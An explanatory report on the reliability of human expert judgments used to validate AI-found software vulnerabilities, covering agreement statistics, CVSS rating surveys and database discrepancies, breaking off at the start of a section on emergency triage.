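# How reliable are the human judgments used to validate AI-generated findings?

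## What human validation involves and how agreement is measured

In human validation, people check whether an AI system's findings are real and whether the AI has rated them correctly. The findings may be flaws in software, urgency ratings for patients or marks on exam answers. AI systems now produce findings much faster than people can check them. By 2 November 2026, the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, showed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Developers also report an agreement rate, the share of items that the experts and the AI rated the same, as evidence that the findings are sound. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the experts' own judgments are.

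One such check concerned c-blosc2, an open-source data compression library. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, analysed its code and reported that one of its filters reads an array's number of dimensions from stored data without checking that the number is within bounds. Bad data could therefore make the program go past the end of the memory it had set aside, a fault called a heap buffer overflow. The model rated the flaw "high" on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2*, a security research firm reviewed the finding and also rated it "high", and the firm Trail of Bits then disclosed it to the library's maintainers.

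### Existence and severity

The reviewer of such a report decides whether the flaw exists and, if so, how serious it is. Anthropic publishes the two judgments separately, as a verdict ("true positive") and a severity.

A person can often confirm that a reported flaw exists by running the program. The model found a flaw in wabt, a set of tools for the WebAssembly code format, and the report included a 27-byte text file. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0GNNMNPS · wabt* records that the file crashed one of the tools in all three runs. Anyone who doubts the finding can run the tool on the same file. In an early search, Anthropic focused on this kind of flaw, memory corruption, partly because it is easy to validate. The program crashes, or a monitoring tool detects it accessing memory it should not. Logic errors are harder to validate because the program keeps running while it does the wrong thing.

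Reviewers sometimes confirm a flaw whose report includes no input to trigger it. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* (2026) shows that Trail of Bits gave the verdict "true positive" to a report that described faulty code in the image library libjxl but included no such input. The firm may have built its own, since Anthropic describes reproduction as part of every firm's review. The c-blosc2 report had no trigger input either.

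People can disagree about whether a reproducible fault is a security flaw. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, described the review of an AI report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours, curl's security team had cut the five to one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives that pointed at shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and the team deemed the fourth "just a bug". In a later batch of 45 reports, Stenberg counted five vulnerabilities, 36 plain bugs and three reports that were not bugs at all. The remaining report proposed a fix that would have introduced the weakness it warned about. A reviewer who checked only whether the code had a fault would have accepted about nine in ten of these reports, while curl's team accepted one in nine as vulnerabilities.

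Anthropic's own definition is somewhat generous. Its true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm as real, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the threats the project tries to guard against. Anthropic says it includes these because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers have seen the report.

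Rating a flaw's severity takes much more judgment than confirming that it exists. Claude and the reviewing firm, Ada Logics, both rated the wabt flaw critical. But the crash report describes a tool running with a particular option switched on, and a crash log can't show how many people use that option or what an attacker would gain. Assessors disagreed about the severity of a flaw in the office suite LibreOffice, though nobody disputed that it existed. Ada Logics rated it high, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TNXYTAEH · libreoffice* (2026). The Document Foundation, which oversees LibreOffice, scored it 5.4 out of 10, or medium, according to the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. That score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines ratings of factors such as whether the attacker needs local access or a user's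 cooperation into a number from 0 to 10.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the AI rated a flaw in the storage server MinIO critical, an outside firm rated it high, and MinIO itself rated it medium. MinIO reasoned that an attacker would already need a powerful administrative credential and could then only read data. A reviewer who sees only the source code can easily miss such facts, because they concern how people install and run the software.

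The share of findings that reviewers confirm can depend heavily on whether they are asked if a finding is real or if it is also severe. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing widely used software, gives results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical, which means that 69% of the real flaws stayed in the top two severity bands. Both confirmation rates are fair summaries of the same review, so a reader needs to know which question the reviewers were answering.

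### Reliability, accuracy and the reference standard

Reliability is how closely ratings of the same item agree, whether they come from two people or from one person rating it twice. Accuracy is how closely ratings match the truth. Evaluators measure accuracy by comparing ratings with a reference standard, which is a judgment or outcome they treat as correct.

A repeatable crash is a good reference standard for whether a memory flaw exists, but severity has no standard as solid. An evaluator can compare the AI's severity rating with the outside firm's rating, the maintainer's rating or a panel's consensus. For the MinIO flaw, the AI's rating was one band above the firm's and two bands above the maintainer's. Anthropic makes a similar choice in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, where it commits to generally deferring to the maintainer when the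 two disagree about severity. This is a sensible rule for getting flaws fixed, and maintainers know how people use their software, but their severity ratings can still be wrong.

Two raters can agree completely and both be wrong. Suppose two experts rate the same ten flaws, and both call the same six high and the other four medium. Neither notices that four of the six "high" flaws can be exploited only by an attacker who already has an administrator's password, which makes them medium under the rules both experts are using. Their agreement rate is 100%, but each is right about only six of the ten flaws. A third expert with the same training, reading the same report with the same omission, might well give the same ratings, leaving agreement at 100% and accuracy at 60%.

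Disagreement is more informative than agreement. When two raters put the same flaw in different bands, at least one of them is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. So if two experts disagree on 20% of items, their average accuracy can be no higher than 90%. The agreement rate therefore sets an upper limit on the experts' average accuracy, but not a lower limit.

### Correcting for chance: kappa

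Raters agree on some items by luck. Two people who each flipped a coin to label findings "serious" or "minor" would match half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the part of the agreement rate that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa divides the raters' agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

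Take an invented case in which two experts each sort the same 100 findings into serious and minor.

| | Expert B: serious | Expert B: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: serious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expert A: minor | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 40 + 40 = 80 of the 100 findings, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each expert uses each label. Experts A and B each say "serious" half the time, so if their choices were unrelated, both would say "serious" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the findings and "minor" on another 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

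Now suppose the two experts receive a different batch, in which most findings look serious.

| | Expert B: serious | Expert B: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: serious | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Expert A: minor | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They again agree on 80 findings, but each now labels 85% of all findings "serious". At that rate, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, which is almost two thirds lower than before even though the agreement rate is the same.

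Statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox, but the tables show why it happens. When Expert A called a finding minor, Expert B agreed 40 times out of 50 in the balanced batch but only 5 times out of 15 in the lopsided one. The experts still agree that most findings are serious, but they agree much less often on which ones are minor, and identifying those is a large part of a reviewer's job.

Batches of reviewed AI findings can easily become lopsided, because reviewers start with the most alarming ones. Help Net Security reported that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of Anthropic's candidate findings by late May 2026. The same week, Anthropic reported 1,752 reviewed findings with an initial rating of high or critical. The two counts do not cover exactly the same reviews, since Anthropic assessed a few findings itself, but by these figures roughly nine in ten reviewed findings were in the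 AI's top two severity bands. The essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* attributes to Anthropic an 89% severity agreement rate on 198 reports. Such a rate from a lopsided pool could go with a high or a low kappa, depending on how the ratings were distributed across the bands.

### Ordered scales and numerical scores

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. This suits a severity scale poorly, because when one expert rates a flaw "critical", a colleague who rates it "high" is much closer to agreeing than one who rates it "low". Weighted kappa gives more weight to ratings that are further apart. With linear weights, ratings two bands apart count twice as much as ratings one band apart; with quadratic weights, they count four times as much. To calculate the coefficient, researchers divide the total weight of the observed disagreements by the total expected by chance, then subtract the result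 from 1. Suppose two pairs of experts each rate 100 flaws, use all four bands equally often and disagree on 20. The first pair's disagreements are all one band apart, while the second pair's are all between "low" and "critical". Plain kappa is 0.73 for both pairs. With linear weights, kappa is 0.84 for the first pair and 0.52 for the second; with quadratic weights, it is 0.92 and 0.28. Studies of clinical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, use weighted kappa because it takes the size of disagreements into account. Since the choice of weights changes the result so much, a weighted kappa means little unless the reader knows which weights the researchers used.

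For numerical scores, such as CVSS scores from 0 to 10, researchers usually use the intraclass correlation, which is the variance from real differences between items divided by the total variance of the ratings, which also includes rater error. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define reliability in this way, as the ability of a measurement to tell subjects apart, and use "agreement" for the degree to which ratings are identical. Reliability can therefore fall even when the raters' errors are no larger. Suppose rating error has a variance of 1, so that a typical score is off by about a point. For a mixed batch of flaws whose true severities have a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If the same experts, with the same rating error, score a batch of uniformly severe flaws with a variance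 of 0.5, it drops to 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33. The lopsided table has the same problem. Versions of the coefficient differ, among other things, in whether a rater who scores everything one point too high counts as unreliable.

### What counts as good agreement

Most papers describe a kappa value with a word, usually from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The scale labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and values above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide for practitioners.

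The label given to a kappa value also depends on the scale used to interpret it. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) compares three such scales. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" for Landis and Koch, "good" for Altman and "excellent" for Fleiss, while a kappa of 0.38 is "fair" on the first two scales and "poor" on Fleiss's. The choice of statistic can change the label even more. In *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, Yarnold reanalysed data in which ten raters had judged the urgency of the same 200 emergency patients, five raters with each of two triage scales. Earlier analyses of the same ratings had found almost perfect reliability, but Yarnold found moderate reliability using his method and called the earlier estimates untenable.

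The labels also don't vary with the stakes. Reliability that is high enough for deciding which of 500 bugs to look at first may be too low for deciding which patients to treat first.

The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that kappa's estimate of chance agreement, 74.5% in the lopsided table, is far too high. In his view, experts guess only on the items they are unsure of, and with two categories the estimate should never exceed one half. His coefficient, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but replaces the chance term. For two categories, the new term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the raters put in one of them. It peaks at 0.5 when the categories are equally common and shrinks as one becomes more common than the other, while kappa's chance term grows.

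In the balanced table, q is 0.5, so the two chance terms are equal and AC1 matches kappa at 0.60. In the lopsided one, q is 0.85, chance agreement is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and AC1 is 0.73. In another invented batch, both experts call the same 80 findings serious and each calls a different 10 minor, so they never agree that a finding is minor.

| Invented batch of 100 findings | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 |
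|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (40 serious and 40 minor in common) | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lopsided (75 serious and 5 minor in common) | 80% | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| No minor finding in common (80 serious) | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

A drawback of AC1's correction is that AC1 is highest for the batch in which the experts show no shared ability to recognise a minor finding.

Real data can also produce a low kappa despite high agreement. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. For one item, whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues attributed the low kappa to the paradox, which in their calculations appears once one category holds more than about 60% of the items. They concluded that it would always be appropriate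 to use AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues, with Gwet as a co-author, reached a similar view after studying pairs of clinicians who diagnosed personality disorders. One pair saw eight patients and disagreed about one, whom one clinician diagnosed with avoidant personality disorder and the other did not. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.86.

The trial data make the case for always preferring AC1 weaker than these papers suggest. One evaluator put no trials in the "community" class, while the other two put four and six there. An agreement rate of 84% corresponds to 48 trials on which all three agreed, leaving nine on which at least one chose "community". The four and six choices add up to ten, so the two evaluators must have both chosen "community" for exactly one trial. (AC1 corrects for chance and so should never exceed the agreement rate, but it could exceed 84% here because agreement counted pair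 by pair was about 89%.) So the evaluators could not agree on which trials had randomised communities. Kappa's 0.04 fairly reflects that, although its confidence interval, from −1 to 1, is too wide for the number to be relied on.

AC1 stays close to the percentage of items on which raters agree, while kappa more closely reflects whether they can tell the classes apart. The methods review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that the two sets of values are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels are inappropriate for AC1. Wongpakaran and colleagues had applied those labels to AC1, which moved one pair of raters' agreement on diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder from "moderate" to "substantial". A reader can calculate either coefficient and see where the raters disagree from the full table of ratings, but not from a percentage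 alone.

### The ceiling that unreliable ratings impose

An AI system's measured agreement with an expert depends on the expert's accuracy as well as its own. Suppose half of all flaws are serious and half are minor, the system rates the severity of every flaw correctly, and the expert rates 80% correctly. The two will agree on 80% of the flaws, and the expert's mistakes on the other 20% will count against the system. Kappa would be 0.60, which is only "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

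Two experts who are each right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on only 68% of flaws. They are both right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). An AI that is right 80% of the time and errs independently would also agree with an expert on 68% of flaws, and one that is right 90% of the time would agree on 74%. Agreement with an expert therefore understates differences in accuracy between systems. Improving from 90% to 100% accuracy raises agreement by only six points, to 80%.

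The same thing happens with numerical ratings. In classical test theory, the correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between their true values multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A perfect system would therefore reach a correlation of at most 0.8 with expert scores that have a reliability of 0.64.

Adding experts raises the score a perfect system can get. If three experts who are each right on 80% of the flaws vote, the majority is right on about 90% of them. This works only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and experts who share the same training, scoring guide and misleading report will tend to make the same mistakes.

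A score can also exceed the ceiling. A system that was always right would agree with one of these 80% experts on 80% of flaws, so an AI that agreed on 95% would also have to share many of the expert's mistakes. Perhaps its developers trained it on that expert's past ratings, the same gap in the report misled both, or the expert looked at the AI's rating before deciding.

### When the reviewer has seen the AI's rating

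A reviewer gives a blind rating without seeing the AI's rating or another person's. In Anthropic's vulnerability programme, Claude's severity rating goes on the report before any external review, and the reviewing firm assigns its own during triage, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The glossary there does not specify whether the firm's reviewer works blind. If the reviewer does not, two effects could raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

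Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment close to a value seen beforehand. An expert who sees a flaw rated "high" at the top of a report may adjust too little from that rating and also choose "high", even if they would have chosen "medium" without seeing it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss its errors, because a machine produced it. It can affect a reviewer's judgment of whether a flaw exists as well as how severe it is. For example, a reviewer may take a confident description of the faulty code as proof and never try to trigger the flaw.

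## How consistently security experts rate the severity of vulnerabilities

Security professionals who read the same description of a software flaw often put it in different severity bands. Almost all research on this concerns CVSS, the most widely used system for scoring severity. In the most detailed survey, two users picked at random would have chosen the same band about 41% of the time, and many users chose a different band when they rated the same flaw again nine months later.

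### How CVSS turns judgments into a score

In version 3.1 of CVSS, the analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics, and a formula calculates the score from those ratings.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent network, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low, high |
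| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads past the security boundary of the vulnerable component | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality | How much the attacker can read | None, low, high |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | None, low, high |
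| Availability | How much the attacker can disrupt | None, low, high |

Each rating stands for a fixed number. When the scope is unchanged, the formula has two parts:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. A flaw with no impact scores 0, which is rated "none".

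A flaw scores 9.8 if an attacker can exploit it over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and no action by a user, and gains full control of the data and the system. This score combines an exploitability of 3.89 and an impact of 5.87. If a user has to open a file first, the value for user interaction drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8.

| | No user action needed | User action required |
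|---|---|---|
| Attack over a network | 9.8 (critical) | 8.8 (high) |
| Attack needs local access | 8.4 (high) | 7.8 (high) |

One yes-or-no judgment can therefore move a flaw out of the critical band. Other disagreements leave the band unchanged, so analysts can agree on the band while disagreeing about how the attack works. For example, suppose two analysts both think a user has to act, but one thinks the attack works over a network and the other thinks it requires local access. The first scores the flaw 8.8 and the second 7.8, and both report "high".

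### One survey, eight vulnerabilities

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had about six years' experience with it on average. They first piloted ten vulnerabilities with 18 experienced users, several of whom said they felt depleted afterwards. The main survey used eight vulnerabilities, split into two sets of four; 97 people rated one set and 99 rated the other. Participants read a short description of each vulnerability and scored it with an online calculator.

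Six of the eight were ordinary vulnerabilities. The other two were weaknesses that help an attacker but don't enable an attack on their own: a web server that reveals its version number, and a login cookie without a standard protection called the HTTPOnly flag.

The team concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope because experts said these metrics cause arguments and depend relatively little on knowing the software. Raters disagreed on all three. For a flaw that let a malformed PDF take over Adobe Acrobat, 59 people rated the attack vector "local" and 39 "network". The official guidance is "local", because the fault lies in a program that opens documents. For a similar flaw in the Chrome browser, the guidance is "network", but 29 of 99 people chose "local".

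Raters disagreed about whether stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs when somebody visits it, involves user interaction. The guidance counts the visit as user interaction; 57 people agreed with this and 40 did not. Raters also split roughly 60 to 40 on scope for all five vulnerabilities for which the team examined it. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Two random raters of the stored scripting flaw would have agreed on its scope 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

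Disagreement over the impact metrics, which the team left out of its main analysis, probably did more to spread the ratings across severity bands. For the stored cross-site scripting flaw, 46 people rated the loss of confidentiality high, 42 low and nine none. Changing the disputed user interaction rating raises the official score from 5.4 to 6.4, which is still medium, but changing confidentiality and integrity from low to high instead raises it to 8.7, which is high.

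*CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the survey's public summary of answers, lists how many people's ratings fell in each severity band. The last column below, calculated from those counts, is the chance that two randomly chosen raters had ratings in the same band.

| Vulnerability | Official score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
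| Reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| Database (SQL) injection | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its version | 5.3 | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 7.8 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Google Chrome | 8.8 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| MyPallete banking app | 7.4 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
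| Missing HTTPOnly flag | 6.1 | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

The average is 41% with or without the two weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. Ratings for five of the eight weaknesses ranged from "none" to "critical". Kappa across all ratings is only about 0.09, partly because more than four in five ratings were medium or high.

An AI that gave all eight vulnerabilities their official severity bands would have matched 55% of these ratings. Picking the band that raters chose most often for each vulnerability would also have matched 55%, so no set of answers could have done noticeably better.

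The team picked these vulnerabilities because experts found them contentious, so a random selection might produce less disagreement. Wunder and colleagues describe an older study, Holm and Afridi (2015), in which 384 participants each scored ten vulnerabilities under version 2 of CVSS. Seven of the ten were drawn at random from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The participants' severity ratings differed from the database's in 38% of evaluations. The corresponding figure for the eight vulnerabilities above is 45%, so choosing contentious cases seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement.

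The comparison is rough because CVSS versions 2 and 3 produce different scores. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the same 113 vulnerabilities average 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3. An evaluator who uses a CVSS score as the reference standard therefore has to state the version.

### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rated two of their original vulnerabilities again, mixed in with two that were new to them. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of these participants changed the severity rating of at least one of their two original vulnerabilities. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different severity band. Twenty-seven went up and 24 went down, so the group hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient.

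In the follow-up, people chose the same severity band as before 57% of the time. For the same four vulnerabilities, two different people in the main survey would have agreed about 42% of the time. Because this gap is modest, most of the disagreement between experts seems to come from noise in individual ratings, and less of it from settled differences of opinion. If that's right, a majority vote among several independent raters would remove much of the noise. However, the follow-up was small, and everyone in it had volunteered.

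Scores that organisations publish may vary less than these solo ratings. In the main survey, 107 of the 196 participants said that other people always or often reviewed their scores, and a median of three people took part in each assessment. But reviewers usually see the original score before they assess it, so their review isn't a second blind rating.

### Whether expertise helps

In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, neither years of using CVSS nor self-rated knowledge of its documents predicted how often a participant's ratings matched the official guidance. Participants who consulted the guidance while scoring matched it more often, as did those who correctly answered more of seven test questions about its rules. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation.

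Many participants didn't know the scoring rules, and about 30% had never read the documentation. The guidance is to rate impact for the reasonable worst case, but 121 people said they rated a realistic scenario, while 65 said they followed the guidance. For a flaw that allows moderate damage with ordinary user rights and serious damage with administrator rights, only 29 of 196 people gave the documented answer, which is to rate the privileges required as high. Even careful analysts can score the same facts differently when they follow different rules.

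*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. After the same introductory seminar, all 73 participants had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from their database descriptions. None had scored with CVSS version 3 before. The study judged their scores against those of the expert group that maintains CVSS.

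On most metrics, professionals and security students had roughly 30% to 60% lower odds of an error than students without security training. But the professionals did clearly better than the security students on only one metric, user interaction.

| Share of ratings that were wrong | Untrained students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 47% | 35% | 35% |
| User interaction | 45% | 45% | 28% |

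Both metrics have two possible ratings, so a coin would be wrong half the time. The untrained students barely beat it, and the professionals were still wrong on about a third of attack complexity ratings. Confidence could be a poor guide, too. One untrained student got all seven metrics wrong for a flaw in a Windows fax program and reported being confident about it. (The experiment left out scope.)

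Among the professionals who described their background, those who knew attack techniques made fewer errors on attack vector and complexity. The odds of an error on user interaction and privileges fell by roughly 20% with each additional year of experience. These findings are based on only 13 people.

These findings are reasonably compatible. Allodi and colleagues studied newcomers to the system, and basic security training helped them perform much better than people who had none. Wunder and colleagues surveyed people who already scored vulnerabilities for a living, and among them additional years of experience made little difference. Practice may help so little because few jobs give analysts feedback when a severity rating was wrong.

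The errors also look smaller in the final score. Allodi and colleagues describe the participants' overall severity estimates as only marginally off, because most errors were a single step on one metric and could cancel out. Raters will therefore look more accurate in a study that reports average scores than in one that compares individual ratings.

### Disagreement between databases and vendors

Organisations also disagree with each other. Publicly known vulnerabilities receive an identifier, called a CVE number, from one of several hundred authorised issuers, including software vendors, open-source projects and security firms. The issuer can publish its own CVSS score, and analysts at the NVD may add another.

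*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared the severity scores that issuers and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave to the same vulnerabilities. The scores differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 vulnerabilities that both had scored. The share falls to about 37% if every vulnerability that the NVD left unscored is counted as an agreement, as many users of the database in effect do.

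Only some of these differences are errors. The authors put their cases to the NVD, to six issuers and to the group that maintains CVSS, and sorted the explanations into eight causes. A Linux distribution may turn on a protection by default that the original software lacks, in which case a lower score for that distribution is correct. One flaw may allow both a difficult attack with serious consequences and an easy attack with milder ones, and issuers differ over which to score. Often the issuer knows more than the NVD. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 02/25/2026* (2026) shows such a case, in which the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and an NVD analyst gave opposite ratings of attack complexity. The analyst gave the reason that they had identified none of the special conditions that would make the attack difficult.

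When vendors and the NVD disagreed, vendors tended to give higher severity scores, by about 1.2 points after accounting for other factors. This doesn't support the suspicion that vendors generally understate the severity of flaws in their own products, although maintainers have lowered the AI's rating in some cases, as with MinIO.

Disagreement seems to have fallen recently. Before 2025, 48% of issuers differed from the NVD on at least one metric for their typical vulnerability, and afterwards 16% did. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang attribute the change partly to longer descriptions. However, unscored entries are counted as agreement in both percentages, so the disagreement rate would also fall if NVD analysts scored fewer vulnerabilities themselves.

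The NVD's scores aren't consistent with each other either. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) used language-processing software to group entries whose descriptions meant the same thing. Of the 124,034 entries they examined, 12,866 (about 10%) were in groups whose scores differed. This figure is rough, because a group counted as inconsistent if a single score differed, even by as little as 6.8 against 7.2, and the software made mistakes when sorting entries.

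The groups with word-for-word identical descriptions avoid the sorting problem. Of 2,234 such groups, 528 (24%) had inconsistent scores. Even these inconsistencies aren't always scoring errors. Three flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product scored 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5, although all three had the same description of an attacker running code remotely. The researchers traced the original reports and found that all three scores were right. Somebody had apparently copied the first flaw's description into the other two entries. An AI that scored the flaws from the database text could not have told them apart.

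### Newer systems

Version 4 of CVSS drops the scope metric and splits attack complexity in two, which addresses two of the complaints. There is little evidence so far on whether analysts agree more as a result. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports high agreement among eight raters who scored threats to a payment protocol for AI agents, using version 4 metrics and some extra factors for AI. Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92.3% of the time. The raters had first worked through two calibration examples, and every threat concerned the same protocol. Shared preparation on the same kind of case may improve consistency more than years of general experience, but agreement could also be high because most of the threats fell in one band.

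Other researchers want to replace the score altogether. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that leads the analyst to a recommended action. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the analyst considers whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission and the public. The result is one of four recommendations, from "track" (fix it on the normal schedule) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible).

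These are still judgments, and some are the same ones that CVSS requires. To apply SSVC to a large set of vulnerabilities, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* treats a flaw as automatable if its CVSS ratings are network access, low complexity and no user interaction, so an analyst's mistake about user interaction carries over to SSVC. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* describes a pilot test of whether SSVC raters agree, but the raters had created the system and are likely to understand its terms in the same way.

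*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied CVSS, SSVC and two systems that predict exploitation to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. Kappa between the systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, which is close to chance agreement. This doesn't necessarily mean the ratings are unreliable, because the systems measure different things. A severe flaw that nobody is likely to attack should score high on CVSS and low on a forecast of attacks. One security team made all the SSVC ratings, so the study can't show whether a second team would have agreed.

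### The case for CVSS

Critics had long complained that nobody had justified the CVSS formula. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested it for the US standards institute NIST. They recorded the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and measured how far the formula's scores were from the nearest set of scores fully consistent with those opinions. The average distance was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, both within the 0.5 that the CVSS specification allows.

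So the formula works as its maintainers intend, and the inconsistency comes from the ratings that analysts enter. In the worked example, changing the user interaction rating moved the score by one point, more than seven times the formula's average error.

Of the 196 CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues, 169 agreed that scores depend on who calculates them, yet 146 agreed that CVSS is useful for managing vulnerabilities. Several valued it as a common language for explaining severity to customers. Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS scores tended to be higher for vulnerabilities that attackers were later known to have exploited, so the scores are informative. However, a single analyst's score is a weak check on an AI's rating of one flaw.

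### What a written description leaves out

The participants in these surveys had a paragraph of text and a few minutes. An expert who reviews an AI's finding may have the source code, a file that triggers the flaw and time to build an attack. With these, the expert can settle some of the disputed points by testing them, including whether the attack needs special privileges and how reliably it works.

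Missing information caused some of the disagreement. Participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues complained 67 times of too little context for the impact metrics, but only three times for user interaction. Raters may also have agreed more when they knew the software. More than half of the raters of the two scripting flaws said they didn't know what the affected software did, compared with three of 99 for Acrobat. Among the six ordinary vulnerabilities, raters agreed most about those in Acrobat and Chrome.

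Even with access to the code, analysts have to interpret the rating rules. For example, an analyst who has watched a stored script run still has to decide whether visiting a web page counts as user interaction.

In a small test of what practical experience adds, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang asked two analysts to score two well-known Linux flaws that the analysts had already exploited. For one, called Dirty Pipe, the analysts chose the same ratings as the NVD and two other organisations. For the other, in the container program runC, they rated the privileges required as "high", because their attack had needed administrator rights inside the container. Three of the four published ratings for privileges were "none" and the fourth was "low". The five sets of ratings give scores between 7.5 and 8.6, so all five would have put the flaw's overall severity at "high".

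## How consistently clinicians rate urgency

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, usually into five levels, and many researchers have tested whether two clinicians give the same patient the same level. Their agreement coefficients are mostly far higher than the one from the CVSS survey, and triage is acceptably reliable according to several reviews. But the coefficients depend heavily on how researchers calculate them. Even nurses who agree fairly well often choose a level that conflicts with an official answer key or the patient's later treatment.

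### The Emergency Severity Index

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. Level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least. In version 4, the triage nurse works through four questions in order:

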